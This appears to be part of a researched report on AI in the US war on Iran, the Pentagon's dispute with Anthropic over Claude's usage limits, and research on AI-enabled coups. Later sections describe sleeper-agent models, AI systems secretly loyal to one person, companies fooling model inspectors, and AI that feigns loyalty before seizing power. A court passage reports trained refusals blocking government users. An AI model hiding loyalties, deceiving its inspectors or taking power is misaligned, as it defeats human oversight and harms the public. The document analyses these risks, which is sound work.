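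Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". He gave no figure, and nobody has published one for Iran like the 20 seconds an Israeli officer reported spending on each name in Gaza. The Washington Post (2026) reported that AI had cut hours of work to seconds. An army could use the saved time to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. Feldstein thinks the military has mainly chosen to strike more targets and that its leaders have confused the number of strikes with success. By July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly warning that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

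### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Those navy buildings were a lawful military target, according to the American legal site Just Security. The school building had once been part of the navy's base.

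O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while 25 Democratic senators put it at 175 or more, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

In 2019 an American analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. The senators described these events in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. The letter relies on press reports based on leaks, so it is not independent confirmation.

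The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes, The Decoder reports. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors had criticised the project in 2020. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew up the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026).

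Software alerts apparently gave the military one more chance to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts what three unnamed sources told CNN: alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned users to recheck old intelligence, and senior commanders had bypassed the alerts for "expediency". If this is right, people overrode a software warning rather than blindly trusting a machine. But the alerts seem to have warned that the information was old, not that the building was a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, officers might have stopped paying attention to it. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether this platform was Maven.

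It is unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. That argument does not depend on whether AI was involved.

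### The case for and against blaming AI

O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's investigation had found AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

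Earlier in the year, sources had told reporters the opposite, as the headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* indicates. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* cited Minab as an example of people blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it. These accounts may conflict less than they seem, because officers who rely too much on software are also making a human error.

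Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). It is believable that he didn't know, since his staff reportedly had to ask Palantir about Venezuela. By the time of the strike, Anthropic was also in a contract dispute with the Pentagon and was unlikely to get a frank briefing. But having a human make the final decision doesn't settle much, because a human presumably approved this strike and we still need to know what that person was relying on.

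At least three explanations fit what the public knows. First, people may have put the naval base on the list years earlier and Maven only displayed it, in which case the military would have made the same mistake without AI. Second, Maven or a language model inside it may have ranked the site as a good target using the same old data, and officers took the ranking as a sign that somebody had checked the site. That would be automation bias, as in Gaza. Third, the software may have made no mistake about the school, but let commanders handle so many targets at once that nobody looked closely at any of them.

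The 2019 note, the old data and the ignored alerts fit all three. To choose between them, an investigator would need to know when the site entered the list for this war, whether a person or the software proposed it, what the approving officer saw on the screen and who dismissed the alerts. Maven probably logged some of this, and the officers investigators interviewed could supply the rest. Neither the logs nor the interviews are public.

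Such a disaster can happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew.

AI might even have saved the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In 2022 the Pentagon planned to use AI in roughly this way, as part of a wider effort to protect civilians that the legal site Lawfare describes.

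That effort also employed people whose job was to raise objections. It had about 200 staff, whose tasks included mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to ProPublica. Wes Bryant, who led the Pentagon's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that under Hegseth the office shrank and stopped updating the list of places the military must not strike. Central Command denied reports that it had only one person left on this work but gave no number. For the worry about rulers who need fewer people, these cuts may matter more than the software, because the government could cut the jobs of staff who might have objected without needing a machine to replace them.

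### An unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts review all the satellite pictures and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered it as of early July, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. An official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

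Cohen's sources suspected another motive. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had completed a third-stage review of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The agency contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" the sites, and its director later lost his job.

The general gave his report to Central Command in April 2026. On 13 July the senators demanded a full copy within a week. An official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further study, which is plausible given the 2019 note. But Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the administration, cited an October Bloomberg report in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry's report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no publication until after the midterm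 elections on 3 November. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and no newer account was available in early December.

Trump first suggested that Iran itself might have hit the school, where the strike killed scores of children. In July he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but he also said, without offering evidence, that images showing pieces of an American missile at the site could be "AI generated". The US military had by then privately concluded that the missile was American, so Trump was trying to use the liar's dividend, which is the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake because AI fakes exist.

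Trump ordered the war and is responsible for it, but nothing public shows that he saw the Minab site on a list or knew how officers had checked it. Secrecy since then has extended well beyond the school. Cohen's sources said that Hegseth and Cooper were withholding even basic planning details from other parts of the military. One of them said leaders only do this if they are "bizarrely paranoid that we won't follow your orders" or don't trust their own people. Even with Maven, the men running the war apparently worried about whether their subordinates would cooperate.

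## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war on Iran began, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made private emails, sworn statements and an internal memo public. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted.

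### What the contract already allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and let agencies analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

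The two exclusions were promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the military used the model. For nearly two years the Pentagon did not treat the exclusions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### From "any lawful use" to an ultimatum

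The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy in a memo in which he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He instructed the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

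The talks stayed polite in private. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Governments normally keep the supply-chain risk label for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*.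 Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. This account of the meeting comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but the government did not dispute it in court.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered all agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others began cutting off Claude within days. Trump published his order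 himself, whereas in most of the surveillance and targeting cases nobody can show what the leader ordered.

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo by Michael on the security risk, dated 2 March. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

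### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That raises the question of why it would not rule out these uses in the contract.

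The Pentagon answered that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations go ahead. Words like "autonomous" and "surveillance" are imprecise. A ship's defences may have to shoot down an incoming missile before anybody can approve the shot. If the contract bans "lethal autonomous warfare", somebody has to decide whether this counts, and the Pentagon did not want that person to work for Anthropic. Michael swore that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If he is right, an officer under attack could have had to wait for Anthropic to respond.

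Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. He may have meant the reported question to Palantir about the raid on Venezuela. Amodei told the Pentagon before Trump's order that he had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

Heck denied under oath that Anthropic ever wanted to approve operations. She said the company had offered a clause stating that the licence gave it no "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. That offer makes it unlikely that Anthropic was seeking a veto. But the clause would not have settled who interprets the two exclusions, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry.

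### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and piecing them together used to take so much work that an agency could do it for only a few people, but a language model could do it for everyone. Each step might be legal, yet the government would end up with a file on every citizen that no legislator had voted for. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not address this concern, because Anthropic was worried about the kinds that are legal.

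He argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons. He wrote that the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted. The Pentagon could reply that it tests every new Claude model itself before using it, and that it knows more about weapons than Anthropic does. As models improve, the reliability argument should weaken, but the surveillance argument gets stronger.

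Anthropic's limits were modest and did not protect foreigners, so the company would have allowed an American agency to use Claude on intercepted Iranian calls. A Lawfare commentator who backed the company's lawsuit still advised it to refine its red lines.

### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. On 9 March it sued in the federal district court in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation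 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures against it. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

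Michael's own memo supplied much of the evidence. In it, he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Talking to the press doesn't make a company a greater sabotage risk, so this reads much more like annoyance than a security assessment.

Evidence also contradicted the memo's technical claims. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed, and the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would then test. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

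The government's conduct made it hard to believe that Anthropic was a threat. Days before calling the company one, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential. Michael was still negotiating after the designation, and by April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in cybersecurity. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it.

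She also ruled that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, and that the law did not permit Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

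On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 the other way on the designation before it. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority. Katsas's opinion held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk.

Katsas reasoned that Claude could be unreliable even without a secret back door. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude before delivery, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over an overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained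 model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

This is compatible with what Judge Lin found. Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, but the model keeps the behavior it learned in training. There is little evidence of actual refusals, though. The one that government lawyers kept citing in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. The incident is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat, but a commander would want to know that before a battle.

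The harder question is whether openly disclosed restrictions count as a "supply chain risk". The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority could therefore apply the 2018 law to an American company without calling the company an adversary.

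According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that this law did not authorise the action, so she did not address the free-speech question. The law's wording gives her view some support, because sabotage, malicious functions and data theft are all hostile acts, and "otherwise manipulate" probably means something similar. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon exactly which uses it objected to. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

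On free speech, the majority concluded from the timing that the Pentagon had punished Amodei's refusal of a contract term, not his advocacy. He had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon still awarded Anthropic a contract. In January 2026 he published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the talks continued. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the term. The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults.

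Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement, so we can't tell from the dates which of the two provoked the response. Judge Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even without the criticism, while the Washington judges required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause. The courts were also reviewing different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't easily explain why NASA had to stop using it, or why a company that sells boots to the army should not buy Claude for its own accounts department. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for those wider bans.

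### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, and that he had skipped the notice the law requires. CCIA, a technology trade group, also warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

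The court had not announced a decision on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, both rulings apply. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott.

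### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

Nolan reported that by the day of the deadline, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes. xAI had also agreed to some classified work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he would seek the same two limits as Anthropic in a deal covering classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

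Amodei told his staff that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". The message leaked, and he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). His criticism may still have been fair. According to Lawfare, the legal advocacy group LASST said that contract language, which appears to be OpenAI's, does not prohibit any use "beyond what is already prohibited by law". If so, OpenAI's limits rule out nothing that "any lawful use" would allow, and they would loosen whenever the law did.

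Nolan did not list Google among the companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms by then, or say what terms Google had. More than 100 Google employees had asked the company for limits like Anthropic's on its Gemini models. In a letter, more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, urged their employers to take Anthropic's side and accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". That describes the bargaining well. If one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, so each has a reason to accept before its rivals do.

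### Whether a company can restrain a government

Anthropic kept its two exclusions, but this did little to restrain the Pentagon. Hegseth could turn to OpenAI and xAI, whose terms allowed what Anthropic's forbade. The refusal also did not deprive the military of Claude in the war on Iran, where it reportedly used the model from the first day. Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon had replaced it.

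Refusing the Pentagon's demand was expensive, and a smaller company might have given in. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The government also has other ways to apply pressure. On 21 June it used export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to two of its models, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*.

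Contract terms are also a weak restraint on a customer whose work is secret, because Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak. A refusal trained into the model works even when nobody at the company is watching. But the appeals court accepted that kind of restriction as a security risk, which gives every military supplier a reason to build in fewer restrictions.

The refusal made the Pentagon argue for its demand in public and led to a court ruling against the president. It also showed that a ruler can depend on an AI company's cooperation, though in this case he could replace the company.

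### The objection that nobody elected Anthropic

Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods may still feel uneasy about a company setting limits on an army. Americans elected Trump and can vote against his party, but they cannot vote Amodei out. Writing for a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Another company might set limits for worse reasons than Anthropic's, such as protecting its sales in China.

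The South Korean police chief who lost his job over martial law had a duty to refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic also wanted to refuse some lawful uses, which needs a different justification.

The best reply is that a company isn't governing when it declines to sell something. Anthropic stated its terms in advance and offered to leave, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The objection would be much stronger if Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, which Judge Lin found it cannot do, or if no other company made a comparable model. The objection is somewhat persuasive when applied to the phone calls that Michael described.

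Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's own lawyers, rather than voters, would usually decide what is lawful, and in a secret programme a judge might never review their decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should set the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law would have the democratic authority that Anthropic lacks, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought. But a president could veto it, and if it passed, officials would still have to be willing to obey it when the president told them not to.

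## How superintelligence could let a ruler take or keep power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader with sufficiently advanced AI could do without officials who might disobey him. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, published the report in April 2025. It concerns AI far more capable than any that existed then, so the argument can't be checked against records and can be judged only on its reasoning.

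### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Seizing power, or keeping it, takes the cooperation of many people.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. Somebody could build that AI to obey one person.
4. That person could then ignore anyone who refused to help.

History supports the claim that rulers need other people's cooperation. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and soldiers often refuse to take part in coups. Davidson and colleagues also cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when US president Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused an outcry, and Nixon left office within a year. If an AI system had been doing the attorney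 general's job, the prosecutor would still have been dismissed, but there would have been no resignations to cause an outcry.

The claim that AI could do everyone's work is much more speculative. Davidson and colleagues are describing AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running public services, persuading people and breaking into computers. They estimate how much of this labour a company could have from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needs as many calculations as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker.

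Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American employee, so the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Even the low estimate would give one organisation a workforce a quarter the size of the world's full-time research staff, which is about 20 million people.

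A ruler would also need robots to replace soldiers and prison guards. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. There will be pressure to make it follow the law, especially in armies and governments. But even leaders with no thought of a coup have an everyday reason to want obedient systems, and it is hard to write down what a law-abiding system should do. For example, if a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, the AI has to side with one of them. It may also know too little to tell that an order is illegal, or a user may lie to it about recent events.

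If all four steps hold, the ruler could also replace the people who helped him take power. His allies therefore have a selfish reason to stop him while he still depends on them.

### A coup from inside government

In an ordinary coup, a group, often of soldiers, takes power from a country's leader by force. In a self-coup, which Davidson and colleagues call an executive coup, the leader uses the powers of office to escape the limits on them, for instance by shutting parliament or ignoring the courts. Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea fits the definition.

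A power grab can also happen slowly. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses "autocratisation" to describe leaders, elected or not, entrenching themselves with advanced AI. They might use better surveillance and policing to subdue the opposition. There may never be an open coup, so generals and judges may have no obvious moment to refuse to cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical popular president who announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. He demands that the systems put his directives first and make only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. Officials resign in protest, but the president continues, and the courts allow it under pressure from him. Nixon's officials hurt him politically when they resigned, but in this scenario each resignation opens another position that the president can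 fill with AI.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, makes a similar point about the United States. Human limitations constrained earlier presidents even as they gained new powers, and Rozenshtein thinks AI removes those constraints. No president can read every file or supervise every official, so civil servants have always had some room to use their own judgement. An AI workforce could apply a president's wishes to millions of decisions.

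A ruler might also keep power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people mainly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If a state gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits, it has less reason to care what its citizens want, even if elections continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how "a handful of people" might end up controlling the political decisions that matter. This could happen without anyone intending it, since every minister who replaces a department with cheaper software may have a good reason. That also makes it harder to say when somebody should object.

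### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make a coup more likely. One is that governments and armies openly deploy AI that is loyal to whoever holds an office, as in the story about the popular president. Because this happens in public, critics have a chance to stop it, but they have to win the argument against an elected leader who says he only wants the civil service to do what he tells it.

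AI systems with hidden loyalties could also help someone take power. Such a system appears to serve its owner or the law but secretly works for someone else. The person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company, who could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually the army would buy one of these systems. No human engineer would have to write the loyalty in or even know about it.

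Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears in their input. Davidson and colleagues treat these as a proof of concept for hidden loyalty, but a secretly loyal system would be harder to build because it would have to pursue one person's interests flexibly in situations nobody had planned for. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a leading model without co-workers noticing. Co-workers become less of a safeguard as people do less of the work. According to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. Its human staff can still inspect that work, and nobody has shown that any company has tried to create a hidden loyalty.

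Detection might also improve if testers try a model on huge numbers of inputs and study the patterns of activity inside it. But they may need to see how the company trained the model, and a company with far better AI than its inspectors have could probably fool them.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as the previous three years. If that happened, a company four months behind its rival would in effect be three years behind, which is the gap between GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent stories, and ChatGPT.

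Leaders could get this access for respectable reasons. A company that builds an AI model with expert hacking skills should not release it to the public, and may also keep it from most of its employees. But the chief executive can demand to use it without monitoring, and a president can demand it on grounds of national security. Restrictions meant to keep the model from criminals therefore also keep it from anyone who might use it to resist the chief executive or the president.

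In June 2026, no company had a long lead. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. The computing needed to match a given older model also falls by about two-thirds each year, which helps latecomers catch up. This is reassuring if progress stays gradual, but if Davidson's 40% case comes true, a lead of a few months would be enough for one company to pull far ahead.

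If many people have AI similar to a ruler's, it could make the ruler weaker. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their past statements. Most voters currently lack the time and expertise to do this themselves. These checks would help them choose whom to vote for, but would do little against a ruler who no longer needed their votes.

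### One path through the army

Davidson and colleagues describe how an army could acquire robots that would join a coup, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. In their example, a rival power is threatening, and military officials want to replace human soldiers quickly with AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some situations.

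Before a conventional coup, plotters have to find out which officers would support them, and any officer they ask might report them. A president with military robots could instead have an AI adviser assess which robots would obey. The makers probably never trained the robots for a coup, but the robots' habit of following orders might extend to an order to surround parliament. The president would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

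The weak point in this scenario is that an army would have to buy large numbers of robots that can fight without human approval, while leaving the most important question about them unanswered. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be careful but fear that competition will make them rush. People still approved strikes in Gaza and Iran, so neither case is an example of an army going this far, but in both, commanders accepted weak checks because they wanted speed.

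In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI that escapes human control and overthrows governments by itself. A head of government has an easier task, because he or she already lawfully commands the army and only needs its robots to keep obeying. Steckler's doubts apply better to the head of a company, who would have to take control of someone else's weapons. Any ruler would still depend for some time on the people who build and repair the robots.

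### If the AI obeys nobody

All this assumes that a ruler can control superintelligence, but some researchers think nobody will. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about AI. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect this to cause human extinction. If they are right, a ruler who tried to govern through such a system would lose power along with everyone else.

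This is a serious objection to the idea of a lasting AI dictatorship, but a coup could still do harm. A leader would be less likely to attempt one if his AI were obviously disobedient, but he might believe it was loyal when it was only pretending. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could well succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

In a forum post about their report, Davidson and colleagues compare two dangers. In both, people build AI that surpasses them and the AI takes power, for itself in the first case and for a small group in the second. They consider the second about as important but much more neglected.

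Making AI more obedient reduces the chance that it will turn on everybody, but also makes it more useful to a would-be dictator. Training it to refuse illegal orders would help against the dictator, but somebody still has to decide which orders count as illegal.

### Odds built from judgement

The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimated a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate, published on 26 November in the Forethought newsletter post *Paths to extreme power concentration*, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people manage to align it.

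The overall chance is lower without those two assumptions. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that people can then control it, would multiply the estimate by both numbers and get about 7%. But the estimate covers only control of the whole world's future, so it excludes a dictator who used AI to take over one country and got no further. The chance of a national coup could therefore be higher.

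Heads of government are involved in more than half of that 23%. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. If the routes do not overlap, those involving a head of government account for 12 to 15.

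An autocrat already has few legal limits at home, so the main obstacle to controlling the world's future is other countries, and a large enough lead in AI might remove it. In a democracy, a president has an army and legal authority but usually cannot build the best AI. If the president joined with a company that can, together they would have the army, the legal authority and the AI.

nonplus is open about where the numbers come from. The ranges are wide, and they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can check whether somebody's judgements are consistent, but it can't make them more accurate. Suppose a route to power needs four things to happen, each with a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The route then has a 13% chance. If the chance at each step were 50%, the result would be 6%, and at 70% it would be 24%. A modest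 disagreement about each step therefore changes the answer fourfold, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to settle it.

The ordering of the routes is more useful than the 23% because it comes with a reason readers can examine. nonplus thinks company leaders are less likely to succeed alone because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

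Cotra is more worried about companies. She argues that armies will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other armies' AI, and could end up wholly dependent on it. If AI then starts to improve itself very quickly, the leading company could gain unprecedented power. The outcome depends on whether the government notices in time. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do, so a chief executive might hide a dangerous lead. Once a company acts openly, governments can retaliate forcefully, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms, although Anthropic had competitors who could replace it.

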